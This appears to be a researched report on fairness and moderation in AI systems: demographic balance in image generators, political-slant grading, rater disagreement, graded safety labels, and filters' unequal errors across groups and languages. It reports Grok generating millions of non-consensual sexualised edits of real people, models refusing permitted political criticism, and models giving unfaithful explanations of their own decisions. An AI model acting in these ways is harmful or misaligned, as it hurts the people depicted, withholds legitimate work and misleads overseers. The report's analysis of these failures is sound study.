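The argument for comparing pictures with the actual workforce is that they should not exaggerate existing differences. A generator can exaggerate them by drawing the most common gender every time, which turns a 60% majority into 100%. Midjourney, another image generator, drew a woman for only 11 of 67 occupations in *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026). Official figures were available for eight of the 11. In seven of those eight, women held more than 47% of the jobs, which is their share of all American jobs.

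Workforce figures can be hard to match to a prompt. Women make up 48% of American scientists in the category that Gupta and Brown used, but about 20% of physicists and 75% of psychologists. They make up 29% of "cleaners" if the word means janitors and 89% if it means housekeepers. Using such figures also means accepting the inequalities behind them, and American figures may be wrong for a user in another country.

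Equal shares avoid treating any group as the default, and would show children that women can be firefighters even though only 8% of American firefighters are women. They also work where there are no real-world statistics, as with talking animals. UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026) describes a test of six leading AI models on such stories. According to Tech Times UK's *AI Children's Stories Have a 'Neutrality' Problem* (2026), only 2% of the characters were female, and the models used gender-neutral terms 57% of the time. If the rest were male, about one in twenty characters with a stated gender was female.

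But requiring variety can produce absurd results when the prompt implies a particular group. In February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini assistant from generating pictures of people after users posted its images of racially diverse German soldiers from 1943. Google said it had tuned the model to show a range of people but had not allowed for prompts where a range was clearly wrong. It began restoring the feature that August.

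OpenAI's 2025 tests check for this kind of mistake by using prompts such as "the founding fathers" and measuring how often the people in the picture match the expected group. DALL·E 3 scored 92% and the GPT-4o generator 97%. Publishing both measures is useful because a developer that reported only the variety of people in its pictures would have an incentive to repeat Google's mistake.

The user's context is the most flexible reference. A teacher in Lagos who asks for a picture of a doctor probably wants one that looks plausible in Nigeria, and a historian probably wants one that fits the period. OpenAI says there is no single correct balance and that it eventually wants to adapt pictures to the user's location. But the system has to know or guess the context, and the local workforce may be even more unequal than the national one.

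*Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) presents a system that lets the user choose equal shares, regional statistics or a custom target. A language model turns the prompt into several versions, such as "a doctor with dark skin", and the generator makes images from them in the chosen proportions. The developer still has to pick a default for users who don't choose.

Researchers often avoid saying what target a fair model's output should match. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), a survey of the field, finds that papers rarely defend their choice of target. *FairGen* (2025) describes a way to make a generator match any target but explicitly leaves open which target would be fair.

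Auditors of a general-purpose image generator should first judge its output against any context the prompt gives. When the prompt gives none, they can report how far the share of women in the images is from both an equal split and the share in the actual workforce. If the generator draws a smaller share of women than both references, as Stable Diffusion did for scientists, the choice of reference hardly matters.

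### Grading political slant

Political slant has no equivalent of workforce statistics, so whoever measures it has to define a neutral answer. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A language model, GPT-5 thinking, grades each answer from 0 (neutral) to 1 for five faults:

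- dismissing the user's political view
- amplifying the user's political view
- presenting a political opinion as the model's own
- covering only one side
- refusing to answer without a good reason

OpenAI's older models GPT-4o and o3 had worst-case bias scores of 0.107 and 0.138, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Answers to neutral questions showed little slant. Emotionally charged questions produced more slant, and strongly liberal ones had a larger effect than strongly conservative ones.

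The grader can judge answers one at a time, as a filter does, but the difference between liberal and conservative questions appears only in the averages. That difference may also come partly from the questions themselves. On immigration, the strongly liberal version mentions children dying at the border, while the strongly conservative version calls for military action against an invasion. It is hard to say whether the two versions are equally provocative.

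A larger weakness is that GPT-5 thinking was both the grader and one of the models tested. If it is slanted, it may treat answers with the same slant as neutral. OpenAI wrote reference answers to help refine the grading, but these reflect OpenAI's own idea of neutrality, and even they did not score zero for bias. Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views*, argues that the test is weaker evidence of objectivity than OpenAI's description suggests.

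Human ratings can check for bias without relying on a model. Harrison (2025) reports on a Stanford study in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in popular language models. The ratings measure how Americans perceive the answers, which may not match a given definition of neutrality, but a perception shared by both parties is hard to attribute to partisanship.

OpenAI also applied its grader to real conversations and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers showed signs of political bias. Most conversations are not about politics, so the rate among political answers must be higher. If 1% of answers were political, for example, up to 1% of those could be slanted. The estimate also does not show how many slanted answers the grader missed.

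Anthropic uses paired prompts instead, and has reported results for each of its models since February 2025. The method compares a model's answers to requests from opposing political sides on the same topic. It can show that a model writes an enthusiastic essay for one side and a hesitant one for the other, even if each essay would look acceptable by itself. However, the two answers should not always match. If the evidence on a factual question strongly favours one side, a model that treated both requests alike would mislead one of the users.

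## Why do people, policies and filters disagree about what is harmful?

An error rate measures a filter against labels that somebody has decided are correct, but reasonable people often disagree about those labels.

People sometimes disagree because the rule is vague. Suppose a policy prohibits "gratuitous violence" and a newspaper posts a photograph of a dead soldier in a trench. One moderator removes it because the wound is visible, and another leaves it up because it shows what the war is like. They disagree only about the meaning of "gratuitous". A more precise rule, such as one that allows bodies in news photographs behind a warning, would settle the matter.

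Sometimes one judge lacks context that another has. A filter that receives only the sentence "People like you should be deported" will probably flag it, while a moderator who can see that the author is quoting a message she received would leave the post up. A judge may also lack the background knowledge to recognise a coded reference. CyberWell (2026), a non-profit that campaigns against online antisemitism, describes a video celebrating the Holocaust in which a juice-box emoji stands for Jews, because "juice" sounds like "Jews".

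People who apply the same rule and know the same context can also disagree because their values differ. When a gay man jokingly calls his friends by an anti-gay slur, some gay readers see him as reclaiming the word, while others find it degrading whoever uses it. More information won't settle this, so the operator has to decide whose judgement counts. ECNL's *Algorithmic Gatekeepers* (2025) adds that language models often misread reclaimed slurs, irony and satire.

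Finally, taxonomies define harmful categories differently. A photograph in a leaflet about breast cancer screening falls under a category called "nudity" but not under one called "pornography". Two filters can therefore classify the same image differently and both be right under their own taxonomies, but a benchmark that uses one taxonomy will count the other filter's answer as an error. SafeAtlas-VL (Wang et al.) compares image-safety datasets, including VLGuard, which has four main categories, LlavaGuard, which has nine, and VLSU, which has 15. These three also use different numbers of safety levels, from two to four.

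### How often do raters disagree?

Researchers often measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and an alpha of about 0 means the ratings are unrelated to the items. DICES, a dataset that Lora Aroyo and colleagues released in 2023, contains safety ratings of conversations with chatbots. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports that it has 123 ratings per item and an alpha of 0.24. The raters therefore disagreed about 76% as much as they would have if their ratings had been randomly shuffled among the conversations. Alpha was 0.27 on a large set of toxicity ratings and 0.44 on ratings of politeness.

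*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar study of AI-generated images. The researchers recruited 637 people in 30 groups of similar size, one for each combination of two genders, three age ranges and five ethnicities. Each person rated about 50 images, shown with their prompts, on a five-point scale for how harmful they found each one and how harmful they thought others would find it. Each of the 1,000 images received about 32 responses, and alpha was again 0.24. The researchers chose images that had divided earlier raters, so people would probably agree more about ordinary ones.

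Harm scores differed between groups, but only modestly. The probability that a woman gave a higher harm score than a man was 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. It was 0.57 for Black raters compared with white raters, and 0.503 for the youngest raters compared with the oldest. The gender and ethnic gaps narrowed when raters estimated how harmful others would find an image.

To see how much this affects labels, the team simulated panels of five raters from one group and compared them with panels of everybody else. Of the 450 images in the bias category, panels of South Asian, Latino or Black raters each flagged 24 to 28 (about 6%) that the other panels usually passed. Changing a panel's makeup therefore changes some labels, but most disagreement is between individuals. In most groups, members agreed with one another hardly more than with outsiders. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural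 Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) cites earlier findings that a person's moral values and rating habits predict safety labels better than demographic group does, though data on them is expensive to collect.

Rastogi and colleagues also compared two filters with people trained to apply a safety policy. The trained raters labelled 24% of the images unsafe, ShieldGemma 25% and LlavaGuard 34%, but only 9% of the images were labelled unsafe by all three. Another 51% were labelled safe by all three, and the labels differed on the remaining 40%. The unsafe label was unanimous for 17% of images in the sexually explicit category and only 4% in the bias category, where judging an image usually requires more knowledge of a culture.

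Raters can agree more often when they choose between concrete actions. In *Guarding with Judgment* (2026), two annotators decided whether a system should allow, warn about, review or refuse each of 27,819 items, and they agreed on 85.5%. This figure is not comparable with alpha, because it includes agreement by chance and both annotators chose to allow more than half of the items. Only 518 of the 4,032 disagreements were between "warn" and "review", and in the rest at least one annotator chose "allow" or "refuse".

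### Majority voting and its alternatives

Developers usually turn several ratings into one label by majority vote. This works well when the minority has made a mistake, such as overlooking a weapon in the background, but badly when it simply has a different opinion.

Suppose 40% of people would call an image unsafe. A random panel of five, deciding by majority vote, would label it unsafe 32% of the time, and two such panels would give it opposite labels 43% of the time. Whichever label the image gets, it looks as certain as the label on an image everybody considers unsafe.

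One alternative is to keep the distribution of ratings. The filter then learns to predict q, the share of raters who called an item unsafe, by minimising

loss = −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

where p is the filter's score. The loss is lowest when p equals q, so for this image the ideal score is 0.4. With a majority label of "safe", q would be 0 and training would push the score towards 0, hiding the fact that many people object. The drawback is cost. With five raters per item, the standard error of a 40% share is about 22 percentage points, while with the 123 raters in DICES it is about four.

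Another option is to model groups of raters separately. Suppose a post contains a slur, and 70% of the people the slur targets would call the post unsafe, compared with 20% of everyone else. If the targeted group makes up 5% of raters, only 22.5% of all raters would call the post unsafe, and a majority vote would nearly always pass it. An operator with a prediction for each group could weight the two groups equally, which would raise the figure to 45%, or let the targeted group's prediction decide.

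However, predicting what a group thinks is hard. Rastogi and colleagues asked a small version of Google's Gemma model to rate images as a member of a particular group would. The rank correlation between the model's ratings and the group's real ratings was 0.23, compared with 0.02 when the model received no demographic information. Even 0.23 is far below 1, which would mean identical rankings, though a larger model might do better. The method also treats each group as if its members thought alike.

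Some developers use disagreement to find difficult training examples, then try to resolve it. In *Disagreement-Guided Agentic Data Curation for Multimodal Safety* (2026), three AI models label each image. If they disagree, they read one another's arguments and vote again, and a jury decides any case that remains split. A debate can correct a model that missed something in the picture. If the disagreement reflects different values, the debate only replaces it with a single label, as a majority vote would.

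### SafeAtlas-VL's five levels

Wang and colleagues used disagreement between filters to build graded labels. For SafeAtlas-VL, three guard models judged users' requests about images and assistants' responses to them. Qwen3Guard could answer "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe", while GuardReasoner-VL and Llama Guard 4 could answer only "safe" or "unsafe". That gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 possible combinations, which the team mapped to five ordered levels:

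1. Safe core
2. Safe-leaning disputed
3. Boundary uncertain
4. Unsafe-leaning disputed
5. Unsafe core

An item reaches the first or last level only if all three guards agree, so the other ten combinations share the three middle levels. To place them, the team measured how often items with each combination were labeled unsafe in two existing datasets. It then grouped combinations with similar rates, and the share of unsafe items rose with each level.

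The guards often disagreed. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because some guards are less capable than others and because they apply different criteria. Missing context is probably another reason, since Qwen3Guard takes only text as input and would miss the rooftop in the "I want to fly" example. The middle levels therefore include both real disagreements about the rules and mistakes.

### How ordered thresholds produce a score

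The team trained SafeAtlas Guard on these labels. It calculates one number for an item's risk, r, and compares it with four learned thresholds, which separate the five levels. Training forces each threshold to be higher than the one before. In the standard version of this method, the probability that the item lies above threshold β_k is:

P(level > k) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(r − β_k)))

Suppose r is 0.5. The thresholds in this example are invented.

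| Boundary between levels | Threshold | Probability that the item is above it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | −2.0 | 0.92 |
| 2 and 3 | −0.5 | 0.73 |
| 3 and 4 | 1.0 | 0.38 |
| 4 and 5 | 2.5 | 0.12 |

Subtracting neighbouring probabilities gives the probability of each level. Level 3 is the most likely, at 0.73 − 0.38 = 0.35, so the model labels the item "boundary uncertain". The risk score is the average of the four probabilities multiplied by 100, which is 54. If r were 0.8, the item would stay at level 3 but its score would rise to 58, so the score can rank items that share a level.

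During training, the team also spread each label over the neighbouring levels, so an item labelled 3 counted partly as a 2 and partly as a 4. This discourages overconfidence where the boundaries between levels are unclear.

Three people compared pairs of items to check the order of the original labels. For each pair, they chose the riskier item or declared a tie. Each row of the table covers 500 pairs.

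| Distance between the items | Chose the item with the higher level | Tie | Chose the item with the lower level |
|---|---|---|---|
| One level | 61.8% | 22.4% | 15.8% |
| Two or more levels | 80.2% | 14.0% | 5.8% |

The levels reliably distinguish items that clearly differ, but are much less reliable for items at neighbouring levels. When two items had the same level, people considered them equally risky 67.6% of the time.

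In a second test, five people judged 600 pairs to check the model's scores. They agreed with the model's order in 97% of pairs whose scores were at least 50 points apart, and in 87% of those 15 to 30 points apart. When the gap was under five points, they agreed in only 34%, with many ties. An operator should therefore not treat an item that scores 52 as meaningfully worse than one that scores 48.

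The trained model matched human judgements better than its own training labels did. On another 600 items, the largest model's prediction exactly matched the most common human choice 59.8% of the time, compared with 52.5% for the labels. The prediction was within one level of that choice for 91.7% of items, compared with 83.8% for the labels. Training on so many examples probably averaged out some of the three guards' individual mistakes.

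### What a graded score leaves to the operator

A graded score lets reviewers start with the worst items and lets two operators use the same model with different thresholds. SafeAtlas-Bench, the team's test set, counts "boundary uncertain" items as unsafe. A news site could instead let them through with a warning, without retraining the model.

The operator still has to choose the threshold and decide what to do with content above it. The levels may also be a poor guide to severity, because they are based on how many guards flagged the content. A crude insult flagged by all three guards gets the highest level, while a serious threat in ambiguous words may get a middle one.

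A single scale also cannot reflect different priorities. A medical website that raised its threshold to allow photographs of breast examinations would also allow more violence. To avoid this, it would need a separate threshold for each category of harm and a taxonomy that distinguishes medical nudity from pornography.

Wang and colleagues tried another way to represent different standards, adding three small classifiers to the model, each trained to imitate one of the original guards. The largest version matched Llama Guard 4's verdicts 90% of the time, Qwen3Guard's 87% and GuardReasoner-VL's 81%. An operator could use the classifiers to see how an item would be judged under each standard, but they reproduce the guards' mistakes as well as their rules.

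### Sexualised edits and the missing question of consent

A taxonomy based on nudity can miss the harm in sexualised edits of real people's photographs. A picture of a woman in a bikini breaks few rules about nudity, but if somebody made it from her work photograph without asking her, the harm is the lack of consent, which is not visible in the picture.

In the last days of 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, to make such edits in very large numbers. The New York Times (2026) estimated that at least 41% of Grok's image posts, or 1.8 million, probably contained sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, put the share at 65%, or about three million images, and estimated that 23,000 of the images showed children. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* explains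 that CCDH extrapolated from a random sample of 20,000 out of 4.6 million images. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found people in minimal clothing in 53% of a separate collection.

The gap comes partly from different definitions. The Times counted only women, while CCDH included men and children. CCDH also counted underwear and swimwear as sexualised, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* reports that CCDH did not examine the original photographs or requests, or try to determine consent. The estimates therefore show how many images looked sexualised. Some of those images may have been consensual or shown invented people, and the estimates may have missed humiliating edits that left the person fully dressed.

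An earlier version of xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy* prohibited depicting people "in a pornographic manner" and violating their privacy. A filter that detected only pornography would have allowed most bikini pictures, and the privacy rule specified little that a filter could detect. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that xAI first responded, on 9 January, by limiting image generation to paying subscribers. Those subscribers were still allowed to make the same edits.

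Five days later, the company announced that it had stopped the Grok account on X from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). The current policy, SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy*, prohibits "undressing or nudifying real persons" and altering their image to show them in an intimate or sexual context. Musk has said that Grok should allow upper-body nudity of "imaginary adult humans", so the main distinction for adults is now between real and invented people. However, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* describes sexualised deepfakes of famous women that were still available in June 2026.

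A company that edits photographs can use a practical substitute for checking consent, which is to check whether the person is real, because it has the original photograph and the instruction. It can block any request to make a real person's clothing more revealing, though this also means refusing people who want to edit their own holiday pictures. A platform that receives only the finished picture has much less information to base a decision on.

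### How Meta's rules missed an impersonation

In June 2026, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, ruled on such a case in *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video*. The case concerns an eight-second Instagram video of a woman adjusting a tight dress, with her underwear visible in a few frames. A user reported that the video was AI-generated and impersonated a friend, who had already closed her account. Meta's automated system had detected the post, but nobody reviewed it until the Board asked about it. Meta's specialists then decided that the video broke no rules and left it up for adults only.

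Three of Meta's policies differ in how they define "near nudity". The sexual exploitation policy includes lingerie, but the adult nudity and bullying policies do not. Meta says a broad definition in the nudity policy would lead it to remove harmless pictures, while a narrow one in the exploitation policy would let abuse through. This reasoning is sensible, but a filter trained on "near nudity" as a single category could not follow all three policies.

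The exploitation policy also requires a sign that the person did not consent, such as a vengeful caption or a report from the person shown. A friend's report does not count. Meta concluded it had no evidence of a real victim, but the Board replied that AI-generated impersonation is non-consensual by default. The Board ordered Meta to remove the video and asked it to treat such impersonation as a sign that the person did not consent.

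Meta removed the video but resisted the wider change. Meta's *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video* (2026) argues that people sometimes willingly share AI-generated pictures of themselves, and that the new sign would lead the company to remove too many of these. Meta also fears false claims if it accepts reports from friends. The Integrity Institute's *Response to Meta's Non-Consensual AI Sexualized Impersonation Under Oversight Board Review* argues that Meta used the wrong policy from the start by treating a complaint about consent as a question about nudity.

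No nudity threshold would solve the whole problem. Experts told the Board that in some conservative communities, a fake video of a fully clothed woman with men can lead to forced marriage or violence.

### How lawmakers redrew the line

Lawmakers increasingly base their rules on consent. The US TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of being notified.

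The European Union goes further and regulates the tools. Since 2 December 2026, it has banned AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent", according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). The ban applies to a developer only under certain conditions, such as when the system is intended to make such images.

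Even this law depends partly on what a picture shows. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, an edit to existing material does not count as manipulation if it neither increases the exposure of intimate parts nor changes the nature of a sexual act. Whether the ban covers a bikini edit may therefore depend on how courts interpret "intimate".

FIRE, an American free-speech organisation, warns against widening the law after every technological failure. It points out that the US Constitution generally protects nudity and sexual content involving adults, including when it is AI-generated. It prefers to rely on public pressure and the threat of lawsuits to make xAI improve its safeguards.

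### Should each operator write its own policy?

Filters that read a policy as part of their input let each operator decide what counts as harmful. The main argument for this is that operators know their users. A breast cancer charity, a children's game and a war museum need different rules, and a fixed taxonomy would serve at least two of them badly. Users can also read a written policy and object to a particular sentence, and the operator can change it the same day. An operator in a conservative country could write a rule against fake pictures of clothed women that a global taxonomy would probably leave out.

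One objection is that the same post may stay up on one service and disappear from another, so users have to learn the rules of each. Filters can also give different results under the same policy. In the Bluesky test by Majumdar and colleagues, Shieldstral flagged more than four times as many posts as Llama Guard 4.

Accountability is also weak. If a filter wrongly removes a post, the operator can blame the model, and the model's developer can blame the policy. Speakers at a 2025 conference session, summarised in Digital Watch's *WS #219 Generative AI Llms in Content Moderation Rights Risks*, also warned that many smaller operators depend on models built by a few companies. Those companies' assumptions may affect verdicts under every operator's policy.

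The Oversight Board made this concern a theme of its work in 2026. In March, Meta announced plans to use more advanced AI models in moderation. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the Board's co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, welcomed the prospect of fewer wrongful removals and better moderation in less widely supported languages. But they worried that language models would in effect decide what people may say, and called for regular audits, independent oversight and published test results from different cultures and conflict zones.

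The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (July 2026) gives some grounds for that worry. Language models refused 34% of requests for critical content about jurisdictions with restrictive speech rules, compared with 14% for permissive ones. The study tested what models would write, and they may behave differently as filters. If the tendency carries over, it could affect moderation even where the operator's policy allows political criticism. The Board also warns that models confidently explain their behaviour in ways that may not reflect the real causes, so asking a model why it made a decision would not reliably reveal the problem.

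In October, the Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) announced further research drawing on confidential access to Meta's new system. It asked the public for evidence on how language models compare with older classifiers and human reviewers, when the models should pass cases to people, and how outsiders can audit them. The resulting guidance is meant for the whole industry.

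A third objection is that the operators' rules are ambiguous. Tech Policy Press' *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media's Tribulations* calls AI companies' content policies "paper-thin". Meta's policy for its AI assistant is just over three pages long and OpenAI's guidelines are just over 1,000 words, both far shorter than the rules for Meta's social networks. Bans on "impersonation" or "disinformation" don't specify where satire ends, so much of the policy that the operator supposedly chose depends on how the model classifies each case. Longer rules help, but Meta and the Board still reached opposite conclusions from the same detailed rule on intimate images.

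Some lawyers would prefer a common standard. Legal Theory Blog's *Aswad & Carozza on Global Free Expression Standards for Content Moderation* (2026) introduces a paper by two of the Board's co-chairs on using international free-expression standards to govern platforms. The Board already applies a test from human rights law, which requires a restriction on speech to rest on a clear and accessible rule, serve a legitimate aim such as protecting other people's rights, and be necessary and proportionate. In the Instagram case, the Board found an age limit inadequate because the video would keep circulating among adults.

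This test requires a company to justify where it draws the line, but does not determine where the line should be. Meta also cited proportionality when it rejected the sign that the Board had proposed for identifying missing consent.

The case for letting operators choose is strongest when the people affected are their own users, who can complain or go elsewhere. It is much weaker for someone like the woman in the video, who had closed her account and had no say in the policy that determined whether the video stayed up.

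## Whose content do filters misjudge most?

Even when people agree about what a policy forbids, a filter may apply it more accurately to some groups than to others. It can wrongly remove what a group's members say, leave them exposed to attacks, or both. Removing a gay man's friendly use of a reclaimed slur is a false positive, while allowing a politely worded post that claims gay people are worth less than others is a false negative.

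### Where unequal error rates come from

Group names often appear in abusive training sentences. If most training sentences containing "Muslim" are abusive, a classifier can fit its labels better by treating the word itself as evidence of abuse. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports that an early version of OpenAI's moderation model classified the phrase "black women." as hateful with high confidence. Training data can also come from very few writers. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) mentions a hate speech dataset in which a single author wrote 90% of the racist tweets.

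Raters who don't know a dialect also add errors. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) describes two studies by Maarten Sap and colleagues. In the first, raters were less likely to call a tweet offensive if the researchers told them it was probably in African American English. In the second, raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate that dialect as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. A filter trained on labels from such raters learns both errors.

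Some groups also appear too rarely in training data. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), African American English makes up as little as 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major training datasets, partly because the filters that clean those datasets remove a disproportionate share of it. A filter that misjudges a dialect can therefore leave the next model with even fewer examples of it.

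Finally, a single threshold can affect groups differently. Sabadin and colleagues tested an open toxicity classifier whose typical score for harmless statements was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. At a threshold of 0.5, it wrongly flagged 42% of the harmless French statements and 58% of the Portuguese ones. It missed 54% of the hateful statements in French and 25% in Portuguese.

### Dialects, group names and reclaimed slurs

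The best-known evidence on dialect comes from two 2019 studies. Sap and colleagues found that models trained on widely used hate speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive when they were in African American English. Davidson and colleagues trained classifiers on five Twitter datasets and found a similar bias in all five. English has more training data than any other language, so a general shortage of data can't fully explain these results.

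Dialect still caused errors in more recent tests. *How AI Fails* (2025) tested toxic-bert, an open toxicity classifier, and found a systematic bias against one dialect group. The paper argues that a threshold of 0.5 only looks neutral, because the filter removes more of the group's harmless posts at any threshold. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) covers emotion detection models, which are not safety filters but use some of the same cues. The best model falsely detected anger and disgust more often in African American English, and falsely detected joy less often.

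A test that identifies groups only by name can miss bias triggered by dialect. *Dialect vs Demographics* cites research in which language models such as GPT-4 described African Americans positively when a prompt named their race, but judged them negatively when only the dialect implied it.

Group names cause errors too. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent about five million queries to five commercial moderation services, including those of OpenAI, Amazon and Google. The services often relied on words such as "black" to predict hate speech. They wrongly flagged reclaimed slurs, replies opposing hate, and content about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people. Sen and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, warn that such wrongful flags can affect people who are reporting or protesting hate. All five services also missed too much implicit hate, which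 contains no slurs or other obvious warning signs, especially when it targeted LGBTQIA+ people.

Filters have misjudged reclaimed slurs for years. In a 2021 test that Sabadin and colleagues describe, four models classified only about 18% to 40% of harmless sentences with reclaimed slurs as harmless, compared with almost all sentences with harmless swearing. This is probably because training data contains plenty of friendly swearing but few friendly uses of slurs.

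### One test in eleven languages

To compare languages, Sabadin and colleagues tested five open filters on statements that native speakers had written or checked. The hateful statements contained no slurs, swearing or explicit insults. The harmless ones resembled hate, for example by naming a group or by quoting a hateful claim to oppose it. The table shows results for two of the filters, both guard models, in five of the languages. The Hindi statements were in Latin letters, which is how many people type Hindi online.

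| Language | Qwen3Guard (8 billion parameters): harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard: hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26% | 9% | 61% | 1% |
| Italian | 26% | 11% | 59% | 1% |
| Polish | 31% | 19% | 64% | 3% |
| Arabic | 29% | 63% | 69% | 16% |
| Hindi (Latin letters) | 20% | 77% | 57% | 40% |

Both filters have their lowest false positive rates in Hindi, but they miss far more hate in Hindi than in English. PolyGuard has its highest false positive rate and its second-highest miss rate in Arabic.

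PolyGuard was trained on English, Arabic and Hindi. Its AUROC was 0.87 in English but only 0.59 in Arabic and 0.54 in Hindi, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The Hindi statements were not unusually hard for people, since individual native speakers had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and on harmless statements) of 0.92.

The gap between Arabic and Hindi and the other nine languages was wider in larger models. From the smallest version of Qwen3Guard to the eight-billion-parameter one, average AUROC rose from 0.65 to 0.81 in the other nine languages, but only from 0.55 to 0.59 in Arabic, and it stayed at 0.54 in Hindi.

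The false positive rates would be much lower in ordinary traffic, because the test's harmless statements are meant to resemble hate. The test is also outside both guards' main task, which is judging requests to an assistant. The differences between languages are therefore more informative than the absolute rates.

Filters can miss very serious harm in languages they cover poorly. A 2023 Amnesty International report, cited by Sabadin and colleagues, found that Meta's moderation failed to detect and respond properly to content targeting the Tigrayan community during the war in northern Ethiopia.

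The team argues that wrongful flags and missed harm both happen because filters judge a message by its wording instead of what it does. The results support this only in part, since filters missed far more harm for Hindi speakers than for others but did not wrongly flag them more often. The team proposes detecting acts instead, such as a demand for payment or an attempt to isolate someone. It has not tested whether this works more evenly across languages, and two of its three members work for Tuteliq, which builds harm detection systems.

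### OpenAI's repair with paired sentences

After the "black women." error, Markov and colleagues tried to teach OpenAI's model that a group name alone is not hateful:

1. They wrote sentence templates that tended to get a hateful verdict, such as "X is selfish".
2. They replaced X with a group, such as "Latino", and labelled the result hateful.
3. They replaced X with an object, such as "black blanket", and labelled the result safe.
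4. They added 69,000 of these synthetic sentences to the training data.

Average precision on hateful content rose from 0.417 to 0.551. The team attributes the gain to the contrast forcing the model to use both parts of the sentence, because neither an insulting adjective nor a group name is enough by itself. Mistral later used a similar contrast to train Shieldstral, but changed the question instead of the sentence.

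The examples the team describes show that "selfish" can be harmless and that "black" can describe a blanket, but "Latino" appears only in a hateful sentence. To learn that "Latino" is harmless by itself, the model also needs sentences such as "My Latino neighbours are moving house", which would have to come from elsewhere in the training data.

The improved average precision is good evidence that the repair did not make the model worse at detecting hate overall, but it does not show how many wrongful flags the repair prevented for any group. Markov and colleagues say only that the repair reduced the bias "to some degree". OpenAI's June 2026 document on its current moderation model repeats the precision result from the earlier version. It gives the current model's average precision for hate as 0.790 but no scores by group. The audit of commercial services found that OpenAI's did slightly better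 than most but still had the faults described above, so the repair probably reduced the problem without removing it.

### Women and skin tone in image filters

In *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (FAccT 2024), Leu, Nakashima and Garcia used two public collections of photographs to test three filters for sexual and other unsuitable images. They treated every photograph as safe, so every flag counted as a false positive. The table gives the false positive rates for the collection taken from the web. Annotators had labelled gender and skin tone by appearance.

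| Filter | Women | Men | Lighter skin | Darker skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-CNN, a neural network trained on labelled images | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| CLIP with a trained classifier | 18.5% | 0.7% | 8.4% | 1.9% |
| CLIP with text descriptions, used in Stable Diffusion | 5.5% | 4.1% | 5.2% | 1.6% |

The CLIP filter with a trained classifier flagged pictures of women 28 times as often as pictures of men. Most of the wrongly flagged pictures of women showed ordinary activities such as sport, eating or posing for a camera. The team found that the parts of a picture that affected this filter's score were mainly faces. In one case the filter responded to a woman's face, although the man beside her was wearing much less.

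Pictures from the web may include more borderline images of women than of men, which could account for some of the gap. In the other collection, which shows everyday scenes, the same filter flagged 5.1% of pictures of women and 0.8% of pictures of men. Stable Diffusion's filter flagged both at almost the same rate in that collection.

Testing the filters on general images would have been misleading. On 11,685 pictures without people, the filter with the largest gender gap raised one false alarm, fewer than either of the others.

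These errors also affect models trained on filtered data. The web collection had about 1.75 pictures of men for every picture of women. At the published rates, the worst filter would remove about 750 pictures of women and fewer than 50 of men, which would raise the ratio to 2.1.

All three filters flagged people with lighter skin more often than people with darker skin. The team advises caution about this result because the collections contain about eight times as many pictures of lighter-skinned people. The team also did not measure how much harmful content the filters missed, because it had no reliable labelled set of explicit images and collecting one raised ethical problems.

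### OpenAI's classifier for child sexual abuse images

In November 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a model card, a document describing how a model works and how well it performs, for a classifier that scores how likely an image is to show child sexual abuse. The card reports missed harm by group. Unlike hash matching, the classifier can flag images that nobody has identified before, and it has a separate signal for AI-generated images. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which runs the American reporting hotline, helped to train and evaluate it. OpenAI offers it free to organisations it has vetted.

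OpenAI estimates that the classifier flags 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. The estimate is based on images uploaded to ChatGPT. It may not apply to other services, according to AiSeek's *OpenAI image-detection tool cuts human reviews by 48%* (2026).

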